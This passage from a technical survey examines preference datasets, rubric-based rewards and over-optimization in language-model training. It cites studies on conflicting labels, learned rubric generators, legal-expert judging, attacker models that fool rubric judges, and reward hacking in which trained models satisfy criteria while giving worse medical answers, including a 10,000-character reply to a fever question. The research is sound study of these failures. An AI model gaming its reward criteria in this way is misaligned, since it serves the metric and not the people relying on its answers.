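Preference datasets with several criteria have the same problem, because one answer can be more helpful while the other is more truthful. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025, for ICLR 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues found explicit conflicts in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples. They propose measuring how much the criteria conflict on each pair and training only on the pairs with the least conflict.

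Suppose there are $\kappa$ criteria and each pair has a label for just one of them, $k$, so the dataset costs no more to label than an ordinary one. The ideal model maximises the average of the $\kappa$ rewards, minus the usual penalty for drifting. As in DPO, this lets one write the average reward through the model's own log-ratios. The reward for criterion $k$ is then $\kappa$ times that average, minus the rewards for all the other criteria. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

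$$-\log\sigma\big(\kappa M+\mathrm{PD}\big),\qquad \mathrm{PD}=-\sum_{k'\neq k}\big[r_{k'}(x,y_w)-r_{k'}(x,y_l)\big]$$

where $M$ is the gap between winner and loser in the DPO loss, and PD is the preference divergence. It is negative when the other criteria also favour the winner and positive when they favour the loser.

Here are two pairs with invented numbers. In both, the label concerns helpfulness, and the gaps show how far the winner leads on three other criteria:

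| | Truthfulness | Honesty | Following instructions | PD | Initial weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −1.5 | 0.82 |
| Second pair | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.6 | +1.4 | 0.20 |

At the start of training, $M$ is zero, and the first pair influences the model about four times as strongly as the second. The loss therefore reduces the influence of a label that the other criteria contradict.

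The true gaps are unknown, so Zhang and colleagues estimate them. They train a small reward model on the labels for each criterion, correct it for length bias, and use it to score the pairs that have labels for other criteria. They keep the pairs with the most negative preference divergence and run ordinary DPO on them. They prove that, under some conditions, selecting pairs this way minimises an upper and a lower bound on the fine-grained loss, though not necessarily the loss itself.

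The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, for Llama-3.1-8B. The subsets contain 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs and 50% of the pairs from HelpSteer, another dataset with separate ratings:

| Training data | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| All pairs, overall label | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| All pairs, label from the average rating | 22.2 | 9.6 |
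| All pairs, one-criterion labels | 21.1 | 10.0 |
| All pairs, fine-grained loss | 24.7 | 10.4 |
| Random subset | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| Subset with the lowest preference divergence | 26.1 | 12.1 |

Raising the share of conflicting labels in UltraFeedback from 10% to 30% lowered the score from 21.1 to 16.4 for ordinary training on all the pairs, but only from 26.1 to 24.7 for training on the researchers' subset. Training on the pairs with the highest divergence made the model worse than it was before preference training.

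The method also selects pairs in which the winner leads by a wide margin, and such pairs might train well even if conflict does no harm. Another filter, which used a single reward model to judge which labels were trustworthy, reached 23.3 on UltraFeedback. Comparing the two methods suggests that wide margins explain only part of the gain.

The bigger limitation is in how Zhang and colleagues define conflict, which they attribute mainly to poor data and not to real trade-offs between the criteria. That is reasonable for mistaken labels, but relevance and completeness did trade off in the question-answering experiment. A dataset in which the preferred response always wins on every criterion gives the model no examples of which quality to sacrifice. Shirali and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with users who want different things, because their unbiased DPO-style loss had to discard every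 pair on which the users disagreed. A developer who cares about the trade-off still has to choose weights for the criteria.

### Rubric scores as the reward

The labels in that dataset are still comparisons, whereas *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses the rubric score itself as the reward. Each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria, a judge grades each answer the model samples, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The paper treats a program that checks a final answer as a rubric with one criterion of weight 1. With more criteria, developers can use the same kind of training for tasks that have no answer key, such as medical advice.

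Rubrics can also help where an answer key exists, because checking only the final answer gives full marks to a correct result reached by faulty reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in mathematics that uses rubrics to penalise such reasoning. It also reports that combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open-ended questions did better than either alone.

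These methods need a rubric for every training prompt, and it would take experts too long to write them all. A language model can write them quickly, but its criteria may not match what people value.

### Learning to write rubrics from preferences

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, used preference pairs to teach a model to write rubrics. Their subject was deep research, in which a system searches the web over many steps and writes a long report. The procedure had four steps:

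1. Generate more than 5,000 research questions and two reports for each, leaving out weak reports because easy choices teach little.
2. Have at least three of 16 experts, all with a master's degree or higher, choose the better report. The majority decides the label.
3. Train a rubric generator by reinforcement learning. It writes several weighted rubrics for a question, and a judge model uses each one to grade both reports, marking every criterion from 1 to 10. A rubric earns +1 if it gives the experts' choice the higher score and −1 if it doesn't. Smaller terms reward well-constructed rubrics and penalise badly formatted ones.
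4. Have the trained generator write a rubric for each question, and train the research system on the resulting scores.

The team compared this generator with other sources of rubrics. The second column gives the share of held-out pairs on which the rubric scores agreed with the experts. The third gives the score of a research system, Tongyi-DeepResearch, on a benchmark of 100 questions after training with those rubrics:

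| Source of the rubrics | Agreement with experts | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| None (no rubric training) | | 41.8 |
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5, prompted for each question | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| Generator trained to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% | 43.4 |
| Generator trained on expert preferences | 65.7% | 49.3 |

The general rubric predicted the experts' choices no better than chance, and training with it brought little improvement. The learned rubrics raised the benchmark score by 7.5 points, and GPT-5's rubrics achieved less than half of that gain. The learned rubrics also improved a simpler version of the research system, raising its score from 40.5 to 45.2.

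A generator trained with a judge model to write good-looking rubrics, without the reward for agreeing with experts, reached only 61.5%. With that reward alone, it reached 64.8%, so nearly all the improvement came from the human labels. The test set contains about 565 pairs, so differences of a point or two are unreliable.

Lv and colleagues take the 71.4% agreement between pairs of experts as a practical ceiling and conclude that the generator has closed most of the gap to it. The ceiling is probably higher, because the labels are majority votes. If experts split in the same proportion on every pair of reports, a method that always picked the more popular report would match about 92% of the labels. It would match only 71% if experts were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

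The benchmark also relies on model judges, which score reports on comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well they follow instructions, so it doesn't show whether the 16 experts would prefer the new reports. Grading took a lot of computing power too. The team used 32 graphics processors to train the research system and another 192 to run the judge model.

### Fifty-one lawyers with and without a rubric

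If people's comparisons can teach a model what belongs in a rubric, a developer might ask whether the rubric is needed for judging at all. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the same 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judge work both by comparison and with rubrics. The 30 tasks came from a private collection of legal work, and legal experts had written a rubric for each.

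For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three answers, intended to be "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The instructions varied six qualities, including depth of analysis, precision and willingness to take a position. Each lawyer alternated between the two methods, scoring the three answers with the rubric on one task and comparing the three possible pairs on the next. The intended levels gave the researchers a ranking that came from neither method.

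| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that favoured the better level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The difference looks larger in the first row than in the second because the first row pools the lawyers' judgments. The lawyers compared each pair of levels about 17 times per task, enough for a modest edge in single judgments to produce nearly the right order. The rubrics' edge was too small to do the same. Answers from different levels received the same number of points on about three-quarters of the individual criteria.

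The better answers were usually longer, which complicates the result. In 300 comparisons, the researchers rewrote the weaker answer to reverse which one was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that part, comparisons would have favoured the better level about 56% of the time, close to the rubrics' 54%, although the rubric scores may also partly reflect length. Yang and colleagues point out that the extra length may be part of what makes the answers better, since good legal analysis covers more exceptions.

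The rubrics may also have been a poor match for these answers. Each one awards points for the structure, style and substance that its task calls for, whereas the three levels came from instructions about six general qualities. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether rubrics are weak in general or whether these rubrics were a poor fit for these differences.

Eight model judges from several companies showed the same pattern, picking the better level more often by comparison than by rubric. GPT-5.4 did worse with rubrics partly because it deducted more points from the better answers, and ignoring the deductions substantially improved its rubric rankings. In the deep-research study, however, models did slightly better with rubrics. GPT-5 matched the experts on 59.9% of pairs when it compared the reports directly and 60.8% when it wrote a rubric first.

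Wu and colleagues had also found the reverse among people, with higher agreement on separate error types than on overall preferences. Their annotators checked short answers against supplied passages for concrete faults, which are easier to specify than good legal judgment. Comparisons seem better for ranking work whose quality is hard to define, and criteria for finding definite errors. Criteria also record why an answer lost, which a lawyer's verdict doesn't. *JudgmentBench* didn't train any models, so it doesn't show which signal would teach a model more.

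### Where a rubric comes from

Rubrics also differ from one another. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tested six sources of general rubrics on four public preference datasets. Inverse CAI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule, CritiQ and the paper's own method derive criteria from preference pairs, while AgentEval derives them from a task description.

The team's method first has a model list 5 to 15 differences between the two answers in each pair. It then merges similar criteria over several rounds and keeps the most frequent and varied ones. On UltraFeedback, this reduced 3,151 candidate criteria to 20.

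They measured several properties. Agreement between three judge models uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The flip rate is how often the winner changes when the same judge runs again. For the fool rate, an attacker model writes answers that aim for a high mark while violating the point of the criterion, and the rate counts those that score at least 7 out of 10 and that a second model confirms as violations. Accuracy is how often a judge with the rubric picks the answer people preferred:

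| Source | Criteria | Agreement | Flip rate | Fool rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 2.8 | 0.56 | 38% | 52% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20 | 0.32 | 14% | 30% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 26.2 | 0.51 | 26% | 50% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 5.8 | 0.36 | 35% | 44% | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 4 | 0.58 | 28% | 33% | 68.2% |
| PReMISE, as discovered | 20 | 0.53 | 26% | 46% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, selected for preferences | 20 | 0.50 | 24% | 43% | 68.6% |
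| PReMISE, rewritten against exploits | 18 | 0.52 | 27% | 36% | 64.9% |

No source of criteria is best on every measure. Judges using Inverse CAI's criteria agreed with one another fairly well but were the easiest to fool. Judges using Auto-Rubric were the hardest to fool and the most accurate, but they disagreed with one another the most, and only 3% of Auto-Rubric's criteria applied to a typical prompt. Accuracy varied too little to be a good reason for choosing among most of these rubrics.

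The last two rows show two repairs. The first drops criteria that separate the answers in many pairs but don't predict which one people chose. The paper gives length as an example, since the longer answer may win only about half the time. The second rewrites criteria that attackers had exploited, for instance by adding a cap on the score, and rejects any change that makes judges agree much less. Each repair improved what it was meant to fix but did little for the problem the other addressed.

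Roy and colleagues note that the fool rate is a lower bound that depends on the attacker. When three people checked the exploits that a model had confirmed, the model was right only 72.7% of the time. Even the rubric selected for preferences made a smaller judge, Qwen3-32B, less accurate than it was with no rubric.

### Qualities that no criterion names

The lawyers' results support an old objection to rubrics from research on marking essays, that experts recognise qualities they can't list in advance. Yang and colleagues mention persuasive force and strategic judgment as examples. A rubric written beforehand directs attention away from anything its author didn't think of.

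Developers can use people's overall preferences to find criteria missing from a rubric. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, search for qualities that a preference signal implies but the rubric omits, and add them to the reward. They report generally better answers in chat, science and medicine than from a single reward or a simple combination of rewards. Yang and colleagues suggest keeping the comparison and using the rubric only to guide the person making it.

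Extracting criteria from comparisons brings back the original difficulty. If the winning responses are both more thorough and longer, the list may include "is long" as well as "is thorough". But a person can read the list and delete "is long", whereas removing a preference for length from the parameters of an ordinary reward model is much harder.

### Who sets the weights

The sky example gives no reason for weighting one criterion 5 and another 4, and the researchers also chose the three weights in the altitude experiment. Small changes matter, and lowering one weight from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers almost 50% longer. A rubric can also weight qualities unintentionally. If it has six items on completeness and one on tone, completeness dominates even when every item counts equally. Xia and colleagues found that training then favours the qualities with more items, and that scores on some others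 fall while the total rises.

The best reply is that a single verdict also depends on weights. Annotators who prefer A have weighed accuracy against length in some proportion that the label doesn't record. Explicit weights let a developer see that proportion and change it. The weights can also come from data, as in the deep-research study, where the generator learned to write weights that reproduced the experts' choices.

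Xia and colleagues avoid adding the criteria together by having the sampled answers compete separately on each quality, so the number of items for a quality no longer determines how much it counts. *MetaRubric* (2026) adjusts weights and revises criteria during training in response to the model's mistakes, while preserving the original requirements. Neither method establishes how much a quality should count, but both can prevent a badly balanced list from setting that weight by accident.

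### Judges that misread a criterion

A judge model may also mark a criterion as met when it isn't. Roy and colleagues give the example of a shop that allows 30 days for returning electronics. A judge told to reward answers that are "helpful, factual, and clear" may give a high mark to a fluent reply that wrongly states the limit as 60 days. Training makes such errors worse because the model being trained learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

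Developers can detect this with a second, stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* describes a check every 20 training steps, in which both judges grade the same answers to unfamiliar prompts. The check measures the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. Developers can also use the stronger judge for training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that stronger judges reduced these mistakes, but the model could still score well with bad answers because the rubric was incomplete.

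### Models that learn to tick boxes

A model can satisfy every criterion and still write a worse answer. In the sky example, a 200-word sentence that explained scattering, defined every term and digressed to sunsets would earn all 15 points. This is over-optimization again, but of a written list of criteria instead of a learned score.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that when models were trained to give medical advice, the share of required points their answers covered rose by five percentage points. The answers' appropriateness, which the training reward didn't include, fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. The same judge scored both, so the difference came from what the criteria covered, not from the judge misreading the answers. One reply to "My baby has a fever" was more than 10,000 characters long.

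Judges who saw the answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and another in nearly all of them. Model judges tend to favour longer answers, so this is strong evidence if the trained model's answers also got longer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar split. A panel of three leading models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when given the rubric, while judges of the same kind preferred the original model on 78.4% without it.

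*Rubric Dropout* tries to make the rubric harder to memorise by leaving out a random part of it at every training step. This should discourage answers tailored to particular items, but it can't add missing items. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts, and presents this as a complement to such methods. Developers can also include items that subtract points for padding or irrelevance, as the legal rubrics did. These items need testing too, because GPT-5.4's deductions on the legal tasks took more points from the better answers.

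## How exploration and incomplete labels affect each other

An answer that meets every criterion in a rubric but serves the reader badly does no harm as long as the model never gives it. Exploration makes a model give answers it otherwise wouldn't, and whether that helps depends on how well the labels or criteria track quality on those answers.

### Four answers and two signals

Suppose a model can give four answers to a medical question. D is fluent and confident but its advice is wrong, and the annotators reward confidence without checking the advice:

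| Answer | True quality | Score implied by the labels | How often the model gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 60% |
| B | 6 | 6 | 39.8% |
| C | 9 | 8 | 0.1% |
| D | 3 | 9 | 0.1% |

If annotators compare only a few samples, they almost always see A and B, and training ends at B. The labels are wrong about D, but criteria that tracked true quality would also lead to B, so improving the labels alone gains nothing.

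With thousands of samples, both C and D appear. The labels then lead to D, which lowers quality from 6 to 3, while criteria that track quality lead to C, which raises it to 9.

The change is gradual. Here the model samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score:

| Samples | Average label score of the answer kept | True quality, choosing by labels | True quality, choosing by accurate criteria |
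|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 8.4 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| 5,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |

The table shows over-optimization. The label score rises from each row to the next, while true quality rises a little and then drops below where it began. New labels from the same annotators wouldn't prevent this, because the annotators would prefer D again.

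The penalty for drifting from the reference model doesn't distinguish C from D either. Under the labels, the best model gives D more often than B once $\beta$ falls below about 0.5. Under accurate criteria, it gives C more often than B below the same value, because C and D are equally rare and each scores three points higher than B. A penalty strong enough to keep the model away from D would also keep it away from C.

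Exploration can help even when the labels are imperfect. If the labels had given D a score of 7, wide sampling would have led the model to C despite the error. But the more kinds of answer a model tries, the more likely it is that one of them is badly overrated.

### The measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized against a small model and scored the results with the large one, treating its scores as the truth.

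They optimized in two ways, by keeping the best of $n$ samples and by reinforcement learning with PPO. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the true score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The number $a$ sets how fast the true score climbs at first, and $b$ sets how soon it turns down. Best-of-$n$ peaks at $d=a/2b$ and reinforcement learning at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.2, best-of-$n$ would peak at $d=2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to 1,000 samples, then found that it still fit when tested on up to 60,000.

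Larger reward models and more labels led to higher true scores and less over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. True scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. A KL penalty acted like stopping training early. It didn't raise the true score reached at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

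They also predicted the effect of fresh labels. If training proceeds in $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same, the true score after a total distance $d$ is $b\,d\ln k$ higher than with one round. Two rounds would therefore double both the distance to the peak and the gain at the peak. This prediction rests on simplifying assumptions rather than measurements, and they expected it to fail when the rounds became too short.

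### Why distance makes errors matter more

Random errors in the score don't explain the downturn. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise with the same spread as quality. When training picks answers with high scores, it picks partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, so quality keeps rising, but only by one point for every two points the score rises.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors are worse among the answers that training moves towards. Gao and colleagues think this happens because the optimized model starts to produce answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher far beyond the point where length helps.

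In the example with four answers, the labels overrate D by 6 points and underrate C by 1. The starting model gives each of these two answers only once in 1,000 tries, so its average error is 0.007 points, but a model that always gives D has an average error of 6 points. In general, if training makes no answer more than $k$ times as likely as before, the average error can grow at most $k$-fold. Because $k$ can become larger as the model moves further from its starting point, accurate scores on familiar answers then guarantee less.

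In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the labels were right by definition and only the small reward models made mistakes. They point out that a mismatch between labels and what people want is a separate source of over-optimization, which their set-up leaves out. Answer D is an example of this mismatch. New labels can correct a reward model that misjudges an unfamiliar answer, but they don't help if the labeller misjudges it too.

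### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that win rates still rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using DPO and two similar losses, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well. When the penalty was weak, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

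The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately, and IPO was less prone to over-optimization than DPO. Correcting for length changed the curves but didn't remove the downturn, so length wasn't the only feature that training exploited. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

### How far a given number of labels can take a model

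Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, answers have true rewards drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the KL divergence, no training method can improve the average reward by more than

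$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so training can't do better on average than the best of the suitable ones. The best of many draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

If 1% of answers are relevant, 20,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 6, and 200,000 support about 8.3. Collecting ten times as many labels therefore raises the limit on the gain by only 18%. A developer who lets the KL divergence exceed what the data supports risks over-optimizing.

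To test the rule, the team had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs, trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them, and recorded the highest true reward each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, growth with $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, $\sqrt M$ explained 80.3%, and $M$ explained 57.1%. These fits hardly separate $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from $\ln M$, but tests on the larger proxies favoured $\sqrt{\ln M}$.

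The evidence is limited because Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training one, and their labels came from the same kind of stand-in as in 2022. The theory also assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. Deliberate exploration breaks that assumption because it uses earlier labels to choose the next pairs, and the limit for such methods is still unknown.

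### Avoiding the unknown and seeking it out

Work on fixed datasets recommends pessimism, which means treating an unfamiliar answer whose value is uncertain as if it were bad. This seems to contradict the optimism recommended in work on exploration, which is the idea behind XPO's bonus.

If a model trained on fixed data overrates an answer, it keeps giving that answer to users and nothing corrects it. During online training, the next labels show the error after a few bad samples. Underrating a good answer is a more lasting mistake online, because the model stops giving that answer and nobody labels it again.

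A developer can therefore use optimism while annotators are available and pessimism when choosing which model to release from the same project. Ensemble disagreement can serve both purposes. The DeepMind algorithm sends annotators the pairs on which its ensemble's heads disagree most, while a pessimistic method avoids answers on which an ensemble disagrees.

### Pessimism for DPO

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a method, called PEPO. It splits the preference pairs into $L$ separate subsets and trains one model on each, using a DPO loss that slightly shrinks the inferred gaps between winners and losers. At generation time, PEPO gives each answer the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to one.

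Here is an invented example with two models, leaving out a correction that puts their scores on a common scale:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Second model | 15% | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| Lower of the two | 10% | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| After rescaling | 15% | 62% | 15% | 8% |

Because the models give D different probabilities, it ends up at 8% instead of the 22.5% that averaging would give. Rescaling over all possible texts is infeasible, but the system can sample exactly without it. It draws an answer from one model, then either accepts it or tries again. The chance of accepting is the lowest probability any of the models gives that answer, divided by the probability from the model it came from. In this example the system would accept 65% of the time, and it would take longer on prompts where the models' probabilities differ more.

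DPO's guarantee requires global coverage. If the four answers appeared in the data as often as in the first table, its constant would be 1,000, because D makes up one answer in 1,000. PEPO's guarantee depends only on the model one wants to match. Its constant is $1/0.398$, about 2.5, for a model that always gives B, but 1,000 for a model that always gives C. Pessimism therefore gives a useful guarantee for answers the data already covers well, but not for excellent answers that are rare in the data.

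Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO had similar guarantees, but they required knowing how likely the data's source was to write each answer. Developers who train on UltraFeedback can't know this, since some of its answers came from GPT-4 and other closed models. PEPO doesn't need these probabilities, but its proof covers only a finite list of prompts and answers, and its bound gets worse with the square of the number of answers.

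In tests on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped significantly, for every base model. Stopping when the loss on held-out pairs was lowest picked a worse version than the best available. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off once the ensemble was large enough, at three members for Llama-3.1-8B and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. For those two smaller models, more members made the results worse because each had less data. These are win rates on AlpacaEval 2 at each method's best point:

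| Model | PEPO | $\chi^2$PO | DPO with added imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The other two methods in the table are the earlier pessimistic ones. The large experiments used a faster approximation, not covered by the proof, that combines the models token by token. The final system also has to run several models for every answer, and it isn't a single model that a developer could train further.

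Barla and colleagues suggest reversing the method for online training so that it seeks uncertain answers, which they say popular algorithms have no mechanism for doing. But an ensemble can agree on a wrong score, as the DeepMind heads could. If annotators always choose D, a pessimistic method would give D with full confidence, and an optimistic one would have led the annotators to D.

### Fresh answers with and without criteria

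Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, varied the signal while keeping the source of the answers the same. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their method, rDPO, starts from 300,000 questions, each with its own weighted list of criteria, some essential and the rest covering useful extras.

The model being trained gives 32 answers to each question. A judge model marks every criterion as 0, ½ or 1, does so three times, and keeps the middle mark. The answers then have to pass several rules before they form a training pair:

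1. The winner gets full marks on the essential criteria, with at most one half mark.
2. The loser fails an essential criterion outright, or gets half marks on at least two.
3. The winner's weighted total leads by at least a set margin.
4. Of the pairs that remain, the four with the widest margins go into the dataset, and no answer appears more than twice.

For comparison, the team also chose pairs by outcome, which takes account of the final answer but not of how the model reached it. Both versions used fresh answers from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, a model with about 30 billion parameters, and the same DPO training:

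| | AI2D (diagrams) | ChartQA (charts) | M3CoT (reasoning with images) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.10 | 82.32 | 77.00 | 81.14 |
| Fresh answers, chosen by outcome | 78.53 | 75.48 | 73.45 | 75.82 |
| Fresh answers, chosen by criteria | 85.95 | 83.02 | 79.11 | 82.69 |

When trained on fresh answers, the model got worse on all three tests with outcome labels and improved on all three with criteria. One plausible explanation is that a model can misread a diagram and still reach the right final answer, so the outcome label also rewards the misreading.

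The gain from criteria is 1.55 points, much smaller than the 5.32-point loss from outcome labels, and the paper gives no error margins. Besides applying criteria, the rules select wide margins and limit repetition, and a right-or-wrong label can't rank pairs in the same way. Yu and colleagues removed some of the rules one at a time on a larger benchmark of their own, where the full method scored 61.01. The score fell to 58.36 without the requirements on essential criteria and to 59.34 without the limit on repetition. Choosing among the valid pairs at random instead of taking the widest margins gave 60.76, so the margin rule mattered little.

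On that benchmark, the untrained model scored 59.48, but its answers were long and heavily formatted. Instructing it to be concise lowered the score to 52.36. Training with the same instruction raised the score to 61.01, which is 8.65 points above the untrained model with the instruction but only 1.53 above the untrained model without it.

The result may not carry over to text. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, training on fresh answers helped even when the only labels came from a program that checked mathematical answers. Yu and colleagues also didn't report scores for criteria applied to old answers, so their experiment shows that fresh answers helped only with a better signal, but not whether that signal would also have helped with old answers.

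### Criteria that guide the sampling

Sampling more widely makes every rare answer more common. In the four-answer example, raising the temperature to 2 would increase the share of both C and D from 0.1% to about 2.2%. Using criteria during sampling could be more useful, because it could make C more common while leaving D rare.

In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) put some of the criteria into the prompt during training. Their method, Rubric-Scaffolded Reinforcement Learning (RuscaRL), is based on a teaching practice in which a tutor gives a learner a lot of help at first and then withdraws it.

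The model writes eight answers to each prompt. The first comes from a prompt that includes the whole rubric, the last from a prompt with none of it, and the others from prompts with steadily fewer criteria. If the rubric has seven criteria, the eight prompts contain 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0. This gives the group varied answers to learn from. The share of the rubric shown to each also shrinks as training goes on, by the factor

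$$\frac{1}{1+e^{125(t-0.2)}}$$

where $t$ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. The factor is 99.8% at $t=0.15$, 50% at $t=0.2$ and 0.2% at $t=0.25$, so the help is gone after a quarter of the training.

A judge model scores all eight answers on the full rubric, and GRPO raises the probability of the better ones. The update applies to the prompt without the criteria, so an answer that the model could write only with criteria in the prompt becomes more likely without them.

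The main test used 500 held-out medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with its own rubrics, and LLMEval-Med, another medical test. MedQA has multiple-choice questions. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 48.0 | 61.8 |
| Rubric as reward only | 52.0 | 56.5 | 62.3 |
| Rubric as reward, with a bonus for varied output | 51.3 | 57.8 | 61.5 |
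| Whole rubric in every prompt throughout | 36.8 | 56.1 | 57.9 |
| RuscaRL | 56.4 | 65.3 | 63.5 |

Most of the HealthBench gain comes from using the rubric as the reward. Guided sampling adds 4.4 points on HealthBench and 8.8 on LLMEval-Med, while a bonus that only encouraged variety added nothing on HealthBench. Keeping the whole rubric in the prompt did much worse, probably because the model came to rely on it. Even when the researchers kept the best of 2,048 attempts per question, RuscaRL beat training with the rubric as reward only, which suggests that it widened the range of answers the model can give.

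RuscaRL's advantage shrank or reversed in other conditions. When the model had first learned to imitate GPT-4.1's answers, RuscaRL led by only 1.4 points on HealthBench, and with the base version of the same model it trailed by 1.1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that imitation and guided sampling serve the same purpose, since both show the model good answers it wouldn't have found by itself. The gains on multiple-choice questions were marginal.

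A larger worry is that the same rubric guides the sampling and sets the reward. If the rubric omits something important, guided sampling leads the model more quickly to answers that meet the written criteria but fail the unwritten one, and the reward doesn't reflect the failure. HealthBench scores answers with the same kind of rubric, so it might miss the failure too. An independent check, such as comparisons by people who haven't seen the rubric, would be more likely to catch it.

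A developer also can't learn from criteria which requests matter most, so guided sampling can't recover the trade-offs between prompts that rankings leave out. Yu and colleagues varied only the signal, using equally fresh answers, and Zhou and colleagues varied only the sampling method, using the same rubric. Neither experiment widened the sampling under a signal known to be flawed, where the four-answer example gives reason to expect harm.
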